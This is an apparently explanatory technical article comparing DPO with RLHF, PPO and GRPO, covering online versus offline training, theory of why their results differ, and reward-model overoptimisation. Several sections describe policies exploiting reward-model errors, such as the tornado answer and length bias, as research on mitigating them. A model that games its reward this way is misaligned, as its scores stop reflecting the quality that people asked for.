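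PPO also lets developers improve the reward model and the prompts. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 53% to 58%, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. With the larger reward model and prompts from GSM8K's own training set, accuracy reached 62%, against 46% before preference training. This needed no new preference labels. Adding maths and coding prompts to the general mix didn't help overall, and in a later test on Llama 3 8B it lowered PPO's average from 65.8 to 58.9, compared with 64.1 for DPO.

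### Offline against online training

In these comparisons, PPO differed from DPO both in its loss and in training on the policy's own latest responses. Lanchantin and colleagues separated these two differences by running DPO offline, semi-online and online, alongside GRPO.

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A program judged the maths answers, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, judged responses to requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT. Offline DPO used the same judges as the other runs, and its responses came from the starting model rather than an unrelated one. The main difference between offline and online DPO was s, the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that generated the responses.

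| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

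The first two columns give accuracy on maths problems. The last two give scores on open-ended instructions, where GPT-4-1106 judged the AlpacaEval answers and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard answers. The team trained separate models for maths and for instructions.

On Math500, offline DPO gained 6 points over the starting model, while the other methods gained 10 to 12. The differences among the others are about the size of the measurement error. On open-ended instructions, online DPO scored 8 points higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval but 4 points lower on Arena-Hard, so neither loss function was consistently better. Offline DPO scored lowest of the trained models on all four benchmarks.

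This suggests that much of PPO's lead in the 2024 studies came from training on fresh responses rather than from its loss function. The responses can be somewhat out of date, though. On maths, updating the generating model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. On open-ended instructions, updating it every 100 steps made training unstable, but every 5 or 10 steps was enough.

Lanchantin and colleagues' results warrant some caution. The team tested a single 8-billion-parameter model. The reward model, Athene-RM-8B, tends to score long answers higher, and responses to open-ended instructions grew longer during online and semi-online training. The team tried to offset this by choosing checkpoints on a length-adjusted reward, and both instruction benchmarks partly correct for length or style. Online training also benefited from new labels throughout.

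Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, found a similar gap with a different starting model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. They compared online and offline versions of DPO, GRPO and KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. The online versions beat a stronger model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the offline versions did. GRPO also did worse offline, so DPO's loss cannot fully explain the gap.

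Liu and colleagues then matched the results of online training using only offline data. They updated the reference model every few steps and limited how far any one token's probability ratio could influence the loss. Training ran up to six times faster than online training. The method worked only when the starting model already assigned fairly high probability to the offline responses. Fresh sampling is therefore a reliable way to get suitable data, but it may not be the only way.

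Xu and colleagues' dialogue results fit this account, because iterative DPO closed almost two-thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO. Their programming results fit less well, because iterative DPO did much worse than PPO despite a nearly perfect judge. Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, found that online DPO matched GRPO on maths. Part of the reason may be that Xu and colleagues used programs from the base model for APPS, and took a correct solution from the dataset when the model had found none. That is much closer to offline training than updating the model that generates the responses every few steps.

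### A 2026 comparison on human-labelled pairs

Offline DPO did much better in the experiments that He and colleagues published in November 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to get a starting model, then tuned the learning rate and KL coefficient separately for each method. GPT-5.2 compared each resulting model's answers with the starting model's.

The first experiment compared DPO with a GRPO-based version of RLHF on HH-RLHF as the policy moved away from the reference model. DPO kept getting better at predicting which of two held-out answers people had preferred, but the win rate of its own answers rose to a peak and then fell. Developers who monitor only preference accuracy would miss this decline.

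The RLHF run had no such decline. Its reward and win rate rose together over the range the team tested, though a longer run might have declined too. In a wider set of runs, the team also computed implicit rewards for policies trained online against the reward model. At large KL divergence, these rewards agreed with human labels less than half the time, which He and colleagues take as evidence that the policies had begun to exploit errors in the reward model.

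At small KL divergences from the reference model, DPO had the higher win rate for the same divergence. So the ranking of the two methods can depend on how far developers train, and a comparison at a single checkpoint could favour either.

With each method tuned, neither was consistently ahead:

| Method | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 84.3% | 68.7% |
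| Online DPO | 81.7% | 69.3% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 73.3% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 77.9% |

The models in the first column were trained on HH-RLHF and those in the second on UltraFeedback. He and colleagues also tested several relatives of DPO and PPO, and the overall result did not change. When online DPO-type methods and RLHF used the same reward model, their trade-offs between reward and KL divergence were almost indistinguishable, which supports Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that the choice of loss matters little.

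A likely reason online training helped so much less here is the source of the labels. The reward model used by He and colleagues was trained on the same pairs as DPO, so the online methods got new responses but no new human judgements. Lanchantin and colleagues used an existing reward model to label everything, including the offline pairs, so offline DPO had no better source of labels to make up for its older responses.

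Results also depend on implementation. On the HH-RLHF dataset, Xu and colleagues found PPO clearly ahead, Ivison and colleagues found a difference of 0.1 points, and He and colleagues found DPO ahead. The studies used different versions of PPO, as well as different models and judges. In He and colleagues' experiments, PPO's win rate varied by about 3 points between random seeds, while DPO's varied by 0.5.

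### How Ultra-DPO combines the two

He and colleagues' own method, Ultra-DPO, minimises the DPO loss on the human-labelled pairs, with coefficient β₁, and also maximises, with a small weight λ, the average over fresh responses of

β₁ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − β₂ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The first term is the implicit reward, which the update treats as a fixed score from a judge. The second is an ordinary KL penalty. The best results came with β₁ larger than β₂. With β₁ at 0.05 and β₂ at 0.005, a response whose log-ratio is 5 gets a reward of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.025.

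The net reward, averaged over the policy's responses, is (β₁ − β₂) times the KL divergence. On its own, the extra term would push the policy further from the reference model in whatever direction it had already moved, so the human-labelled pairs have to supply the direction. In practice, the policy generates two responses to each prompt, and the update uses the difference between each response's implicit reward and the average of the two, as in GRPO.

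Ultra-DPO had the best score on both datasets. Trained on half of HH-RLHF's labels, it beat every other method trained on all of them. It also had the highest win rate with a different model and dataset, Llama-3.1 8B and HelpSteer3, at 69.3%, against 65.8% for DPO and 62.6% for GRPO. On HH-RLHF, training after supervised fine-tuning took 27.9 GPU-hours for Ultra-DPO, 18.7 for DPO, 30.6 for GRPO and 58.1 for PPO. The GRPO and PPO figures include the 12.5 hours needed to train the reward model.

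However, the implicit reward was not good at ranking the fresh responses. It agreed with GPT-5.2 on 60% of pairs early in training and about 55% at the end, when guessing would give 50%. The win rate also depended heavily on the weight λ. At 0.03, the setting for the main results, the final win rate was 87.8%. At 0.05 it peaked at 86.9% and then fell to 54.9%, and at 0.10 it ended at 2.2%. Because the method can fail this abruptly, it needs testing on larger models and with human judges before developers can rely on its lead.

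### What developers use

Several recently published training recipes for open models include DPO or RLHF alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lanchantin and colleagues found one reason to mix reward sources. Training on open-ended instructions alone, with a reward model scoring the responses, cut accuracy on Math500 from 47% to 35%. Training on maths and instructions together raised it to 57% and also improved scores on both instruction benchmarks.

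The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* models go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In the last stage, programs check answers where they can and a language model grades open-ended chat. The scores of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage show that DPO and reinforcement learning helped with different things:

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
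|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

DPO brought almost all of the gain in programming and most of the gain in chat, while reinforcement learning brought all of the gain in following exact instructions. As with Instella-MoE, the chosen responses in the DPO pairs came from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a much smaller one, so the pairs didn't reflect anyone's preferences. More supervised fine-tuning on the large model's responses had made the Olmo model worse, but the same responses improved it when paired with bad ones. According to *Olmo 3*, most developers of recent reasoning models had skipped preference training because they saw it as a tool for matching human tastes.

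Nvidia has mostly kept the separate reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning in many task environments at once, and RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training first on verifiable tasks, then on software engineering, and then with RLHF to improve instruction following and the general quality of interactions. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), from October, reports RLHF and several stages of reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools.

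The reward model in these recipes can now be a language model that writes out its judgement, rather than a network that outputs one number. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used such a generative reward model to compare every pair of responses that the policy had written to a prompt, so eight responses would need 28 comparisons. The developers combined the results into a reward for each response, adjusted it for length and added a bonus for good answers that were also short.

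Nvidia also uses DPO. In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), an offline preference stage comes straight after supervised fine-tuning and before four stages of reinforcement learning. It combines the DPO loss with a second loss that teaches the model to tell good individual responses from bad ones. The labels are based on whether a response reached the correct outcome, so here too DPO learns from correctness rather than subjective preference.

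Developers of closed models disclose much less. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in detail in 2022, including the number of prompts at each stage, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable details for their current flagship models. They do not say which preference losses they use, how many of the labels come from people, or in what order the stages run. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much DPO, RLHF or a combination of the two contributed to those models.

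## Why do the results differ if both methods have the same optimum?

In theory, RLHF and DPO should produce the same policy. In many experiments they don't, and training with a reward model has more often given better results. This is puzzling because the reward model learns only from the labels that DPO also uses. The equivalence assumes that the data cover the responses that matter, that labels are plentiful, and that both networks can represent the right answer. Each proposed explanation is that a different one of these assumptions fails. One well-supported explanation is that learning to judge responses well takes fewer labels than learning to write good ones. However, much of the evidence for it comes from one summarisation task, and other explanations fit many of the same results.

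### When the two methods must agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which RLHF and DPO return exactly the same policy. The reward functions that the reward model can represent must be exactly the implicit rewards of the policies that the policy network can represent. Reward-model training and DPO then minimise the same loss over the same set of reward functions, so they arrive at the same one. RLHF still has to find the best policy for that reward, but DPO already has it, because the reward is that policy's own implicit reward.

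The theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum at every stage and that the network can represent the policies that fit the labels best. It doesn't require a large dataset or good labels, since both methods make the same mistakes when the data is limited or wrong. If several reward functions fit the labels equally well, the theorem guarantees only that the two methods have the same set of optima, so the methods may end up at different ones.

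Information theory also suggests that a reward model shouldn't help. By the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source, so a reward model can at best preserve the information that the labels contain about the raters' preferences. Labelling new responses adds no further information about those preferences if the judge was trained on the original pairs.

### A controlled experiment in which they disagree

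Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the gap disappears in practice when the theorem's conditions nearly hold. They used the Reddit summarisation data and Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. To rule out differences between PPO and DPO as optimisers, they used the DPO loss throughout.

Offline DPO trained on about 93,000 human-labelled pairs. For online DPO, the team trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Both runs used the same settings and number of training steps. The team sampled only once, before training began, so the online run was a single round of iterative DPO rather than fully online training.

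GPT-4o preferred the online model's summaries more often. The gap in win rate stayed at 10 to 12 points when the team varied the amount of data, and a second pass of offline DPO over the pairs did not close it. However, a round of online DPO improved the offline DPO policy without any new human labels. The online method also did better when the team measured the training objective directly instead of asking GPT-4o.

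### Does DPO drift where it has no data?

In the earlier three-response example, DPO trained only on comparisons between A and B could give C, the worst response, a probability of 0.90. RLHF's KL penalty discourages such a policy because the penalty is averaged over the policy's own responses. With β = 1, the penalty for this policy would be 1.16, so RLHF would choose it only if the reward model scored C at about 5 instead of its true reward of 0. An error this large is possible if the reward model was trained without C.

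This is a problem of *coverage*, meaning how well the preference data represent the responses a policy might give. According to Swamy and colleagues, Song and colleagues proved in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that DPO needs better coverage than RLHF. With weaker coverage, DPO cannot reliably keep the policy close to the reference model.

An experiment in *Beyond RLHF* (2025) suggests that this drift is real but explains little of DPO's disadvantage. It compared DPO and RLHF with a DPO-like method that adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples. GPT-4 judged the resulting Reddit summaries against human-written ones:

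| Method | Win rate, 2.8B model | KL divergence, 2.8B | Win rate, 6.9B model | KL divergence, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3% | 64 | 55.6% | 54 |
| DPO-like loss with KL penalty | 49.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 24 |
| RLHF | 72.0% | 25 | 82.0% | 24 |

The penalty cut the KL divergence by more than half, but the win rate rose by only 1.8 and 3.4 points and stayed about 23 points below that of RLHF. The comparison is imperfect because the DPO-like method also drops the reference model from the main loss. Swamy and colleagues also found that the gap remained in their own experiment, where both versions of DPO used the same form of regularisation.

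*Beyond RLHF* also tested two methods that fit the policy to a reward model's scores with a supervised loss. Both did about as well as RLHF, so the difference doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning itself.

### Fresh samples, easier optimisation and broader data

Feedback on responses that the policy is likely to give may be more useful than feedback on responses from elsewhere. Tang and colleagues settled on this explanation in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024) after ruling out several others. Swamy and colleagues object that it lacks a mechanism, because the labels on fresh responses are predictions from a reward model trained on the old pairs. Given that reward model, a developer with unlimited computing power could work out the best policy without sampling anything. But real developers have limited computing power, so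 the objection doesn't rule out a practical benefit.

Swamy and colleagues tested whether fresh samples make the optimisation easier, just as filling in a few extra squares makes a Sudoku easier to solve even if the original squares already determined the solution. They nearly tripled the number of prompts in online DPO and used the reward model to label the extra responses. The win rate barely changed, which counts against the idea, although the original prompts may already have provided most of the benefit.

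The reward model's advantage doesn't seem to depend on making better use of varied data. The human-labelled pairs contained summaries from many different policies, so the team built a narrower dataset in which every summary came from the fine-tuned starting model and GPT-4o picked the winners. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy.

However, the same experiment gives some support to the fresh-samples explanation. Online DPO from the starting model did no better than offline DPO, although it had been clearly ahead on the human-labelled data. This time the offline pairs also came from the starting model, so sampling from that model no longer gave online DPO an advantage. The further improvement came from new samples drawn from the policy that offline DPO had produced.

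### Reward models judge new answers better

The reward model may also score new responses more accurately than the policy's implicit reward does. Lin and colleagues found this when the prompts or responses came from outside the training data, and Razin and colleagues traced the difference to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording.

Swamy and colleagues compared three scorers built from the same network: an ordinary reward model, the policy's log-probabilities without a reference model, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the ordinary reward model was the most accurate and the implicit reward the least. They also used each scorer to pick the best of N summaries written by the starting model or by the DPO policy. As N grew, the quality of the chosen summaries followed the same order.

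These results partly conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who had found no difference on held-out pairs from the training data. Razin and colleagues often found the implicit reward less accurate on such pairs, which supports Swamy and colleagues' finding. Better generalisation is only a partial explanation, because it leaves open why two nearly identical networks trained on the same pairs should generalise differently.

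### Is judging simpler to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that in many tasks it is easier to judge an answer than to produce one. They assume that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. If so, reward-model training can find a fairly simple reward from limited labels, and the second stage of RLHF only has to find the best policy for that reward. DPO effectively searches among all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward.

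A policy is more complicated than a reward because it has to choose each token before the answer is complete. Suppose that after opening X the reference model is equally likely to produce an ending worth 2 or one worth 0, while opening Y always leads to an ending worth 1. Both openings give an average reward of 1. But under the best policy with β = 1, the value of X is log(½e² + ½e⁰) = 1.43 and the value of Y is 1, because the policy can favour the better ending after X. DPO has to learn values like these for every partial answer, while a reward model only has to score finished answers.

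To check that judging summaries is a simple task, the team used reward models of different sizes to choose among sampled summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

They then looked for tasks where online DPO should lose its advantage. One was writing two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training examples, and online DPO improved on the offline DPO policy by about 1 point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many of a summary's words also appear, in the same order, in a human-written summary. To judge a summary by this measure, a model would effectively need the human-written one, which it could then simply output. Online DPO did not improve the score. More offline training still raised it slightly, so the policy had not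 reached the maximum.

Other explanations could account for both results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the training pairs cover a larger share of them, and coverage problems should shrink too. With ROUGE-L, a reward model without access to the human-written summary will probably score new summaries inaccurately, and that alone could be enough to stop training on its labels from helping.

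### When a network cannot represent the right answer

The equivalence theorem also assumes that the networks can represent what they need to learn. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when they cannot, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| Can represent the right answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward model and policy | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
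| Reward model only | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| Policy only | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| Neither | Equal if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

Their examples use three responses. A and B are equally good, with a reward of, say, 1 each, and C has a reward of 0. The restricted network has to score C exactly halfway between A and B.

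Under this restriction, DPO gives A and B equal scores because raters are indifferent between them. C's score must then be the same, so all three responses keep a probability of one third and the average reward is 0.67 for any β. RLHF with an accurate reward model can achieve a higher average reward by favouring A over B. If it raises A's probability to 0.95, C's falls to about 0.05 and the average reward rises to 0.95. The policy then almost never answers B, but the KL penalty for this is small when β is small.

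If the restriction is on the reward model instead, all three responses get the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. But DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the optimum.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can make a restricted policy worse than it was before training. DPO finds the implicit reward that best matches the raters' choices among those the policy can represent, and it weights each comparison by how often it appears in the data. When no available reward matches all the choices, the result depends on which comparisons are most common.

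Their example has the same halfway restriction, but the rewards are now 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. With β = 1 and unlimited, accurately labelled comparisons, the results are:

| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, all three comparisons equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
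| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

When almost all comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises the probability of A to match them. The restriction then forces the probability of B down, although B is the best response. RLHF with the true reward cannot lower the average reward in this way. The example is extreme, since the policy has only one adjustable parameter, but it shows that DPO can fail even if the starting policy is equally likely to give every response. Gopalan and colleagues also question the counter-example in Song and colleagues' coverage argument, because they see no proof that DPO training would reach the bad policy in it.

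Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the loss so that the fitted reward is not limited to what the policy can represent. In their language-model experiments, it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), treating an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model, online DPO beat RLHF. Online DPO also won when they restricted both networks, probably because the reward model was more limited than the policy.

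It is harder to tell which case applies to larger models. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model was much smaller than its largest policy, but a small reward model may be enough if judging is simple. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win in the original DPO paper's sentiment experiment to PPO's weak reward model, but DPO also beat PPO there when PPO used the true reward.

### How much data does each method need?

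Limited data can separate the two methods even if both networks are adequate. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analysed simplified models in which the reward has d_R parameters and the policy has d_P. Leaving aside constants and the cost of staying near the reference model, the average reward falls short of the optimum by about

√(d_R / n) for RLHF and d_P / (βn) for DPO,

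where n is the number of preference pairs. A small β makes DPO's statistical error larger, while a large β holds the policy too close to the reference model. With the best compromise, DPO's error is about √(d_P / n). For a million pairs, 100 reward parameters and 10,000 policy parameters, this gives 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO.

The comparison changes if the reward model cannot represent the true reward. RLHF then has an extra error that more data cannot remove, while DPO can reduce its error by lowering β as the dataset grows. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' analysis of the case where the policy model is expressive enough but the reward model is not.

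In Nika and colleagues' analysis, RLHF's advantage with a well-chosen β comes from the reward model having fewer parameters than the policy. Shi and colleagues found that RLHF can need less data even when both have the same number. In their example, answers have two tokens and d measurable features, but raters care about only k of those features, and the reward for the first token depends on those k. DPO also has to learn how good the possible second tokens are, which can depend on all d features, so it loses the benefit of the reward depending on only k.

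Error here is the average squared mistake in the predicted reward gap between two answers. With d features, k of which matter, and n pairs of answers, DPO's error is of order d/n, while reward-model training can achieve k log d / n. For 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, and a million pairs, these come to 0.001 and about 0.00007. Ignoring constants, reward-model training would need only about 69,000 pairs to match the error DPO reaches with a million.

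However, the k log d / n result requires searching for the best set of k features, which is generally impractical when d is large. For a practical alternative, Shi and colleagues proved only an error of order √(k log d / n), which is about 0.008 in this example and worse than DPO's 0.001. DPO's lower limit of d/n applies only when n is at least roughly d², and for datasets that large the practical method's guarantee is never better than DPO's rate. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method. The theory therefore shows how DPO could need more data, but not how much more developers should expect.

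Shi and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence. They trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, either as an ordinary reward model or with DPO. As the number of pairs fell, the ordinary reward model judged answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did.

*Beyond RLHF* combines this argument with coverage. In its error bound for DPO-like training, poor coverage multiplies the complexity of the policy class. For RLHF-like training, it multiplies only the complexity of the reward class, because the policy learns from its own samples and only the reward model needs the fixed dataset. If rewards are simpler than policies, the RLHF-like bound can be much smaller. But these are upper bounds, so a larger one for DPO doesn't prove that its actual error is larger.

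### Where the explanations conflict

In the route-finding test by Razin and colleagues, the policy could identify correct answers but not generate them, which counts against a simple version of the generation-verification argument. They also proved that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the chance of generating a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is 148, so if the reference model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may still need about 7 billion attempts.

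The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not how many labels DPO would need to find it, so it doesn't refute the argument that policies need more data. But the implicit reward's dependence on wording could be a problem even when judging a response is no simpler than writing one.

The researchers also disagree about whether online DPO can make up for a limited policy. Shi and colleagues proved that it sometimes cannot, even with true preference labels on carefully chosen samples. They cite as support Swamy and colleagues' experiment with the narrower dataset, where online DPO brought little improvement. Swamy and colleagues emphasise that it did improve the offline DPO policy. Shi and colleagues also found that online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO when both networks are limited in the same way. That result also assumes true preference labels, whereas developers usually get labels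 from a reward model.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation does not easily account for the results of a 2026 comparison by He and colleagues. There, too, the reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO, but neither RLHF nor DPO was consistently ahead after tuning. Poor tuning of DPO does not obviously explain why the two studies differ, because Swamy and colleagues also tuned offline DPO carefully. However, the teams used different models and tasks, and how simple judging is relative to writing may vary by task.

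More data could help decide between the explanations. If DPO's problem is that policies take more labels to learn, its disadvantage should disappear once there are enough. If the policy cannot represent the right answer, the disadvantage can remain even with unlimited data. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points from small fractions of the dataset up to all 93,000 pairs. They suspect that closing the gap in summarisation would take far more pairs than that.

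## How does training against a learned reward model go wrong?

RLHF's advantage over DPO depends on how well the reward model scores answers that nobody has labelled. Those scores are only estimates of quality, and the policy is trained to raise them. Quality rises too at first, but if training continues long enough, the score usually keeps climbing while quality levels off and then falls. This is called overoptimisation. Faults in the labels cause a separate problem, because a reward model that predicts raters' choices well will also reproduce their biases. Even a reward model that ranks answers correctly can be of little use if it gives the policy's answers such similar scores that training barely changes the policy.

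### Why score and quality come apart

Suppose the reward model's score for each answer is the answer's true quality plus a random error. Picking the highest-scoring answer then favours both good answers and answers with positive errors. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25, then on average 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80% of any gain in score reflects better quality. An answer that scores 2 points above average is therefore only 1.6 points better than average, on average. Errors of this kind reduce the gain from optimisation, but they cannot make average quality fall, because higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

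Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mainly blame the fall on training moving the policy away from the distribution of answers used to fit the reward model. For example, the longer answer in the labelled pairs may almost always be the better one, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then learns to write answers longer than any in the labelled data, and the reward model keeps rewarding the extra length after it stops helping.

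A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor predictor of how it will behave during training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task, using the same model size and data and varying only the random seeds. On held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter reward models were all about 71% accurate, with a standard deviation of less than a percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. They agreed even less on answers from a policy trained against one of them.

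### Where true quality peaks

Measuring how answer quality rises and then falls during optimisation would take a huge number of human labels. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human raters and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

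They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was PPO without a KL penalty. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward closely followed

d × (α − βd) for best-of-n, and d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

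Roughly, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast overoptimisation reduces the gain. Each formula peaks where its slope is zero. The table shows the peaks for illustrative values of α and β, with gains measured in standard deviations of the gold reward.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | 0.80 and 0.16 | 0.45 and 0.15 |
| d at the peak | α / 2β = 2.5 | exp(α/β − 1) = 7.4 |
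| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 55 |
| Gain at the peak | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| KL divergence where the gain is gone | 25 | 403 |

In this example, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples, which is impractical, whereas reinforcement learning can keep running. In the real experiments, reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit suited to one method does not carry over to the other.

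Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and in the reinforcement-learning example, cutting β from 0.15 to 0.12 would raise the peak from 1.11 to 1.88. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large reward models did little better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one and peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

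One of their examples shows both the effect and a limit of the method. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but cut the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model makes mistakes too, and the curves only measure how far the proxy departs from it.

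Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. In their simplified model, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the most the labels can do is identify the best of those. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution improves only as √(2 log N), which is very slow.

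To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. For a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong. It implies that with ten times as many labels, the KL limit should rise by only about 2.3. However, they did not train any policies, and reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than the selection methods they tested for the same amount of optimisation.

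### Limiting the drift and combining reward models

The standard safeguard is the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early. The policy stayed closer to its starting point, but at any given KL divergence its gold reward was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Training can also end before overoptimisation begins, as may have happened in He and colleagues' RLHF run.

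A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation can reduce the policy's performance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with openly available models and, in some runs, made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between raters. With a single reward model, PPO needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, and the resulting policy was considerably worse than with a weaker penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that the labelled answers often come from models other than the reference model, so staying near the reference model doesn't guarantee accurate scores.

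Coste and colleagues instead used an ensemble of five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Suppose they score an answer 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 0.2. The mean is 1.6, which still looks good, but taking the lowest score gives 0.2. A compromise is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, which gives 1.35 if the multiple is 0.5. Both cautious rules make it harder for the policy to get a high reward by exploiting an error that only some of the reward models share.

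With best-of-n, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% when the labels were correct and about 75% when a quarter were wrong. Overoptimisation occurred only with the plain mean when labels were noisy, and not with the cautious rules. With PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. The penalty's coefficient was 0.01, a twentieth of what was needed with a single reward model.

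Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data for two of their three tasks, were less optimistic. Their ensembles also beat single reward models, especially when the members had different pretraining seeds, but they didn't correct errors that all the members shared. Policies trained for summary quality still wrote too much, those trained for factual accuracy wrote too little, and those trained to be helpful overused stock formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. As an ensemble grows, training approaches the best policy for the members' average reward, which is the wrong target if they all share the same bias.

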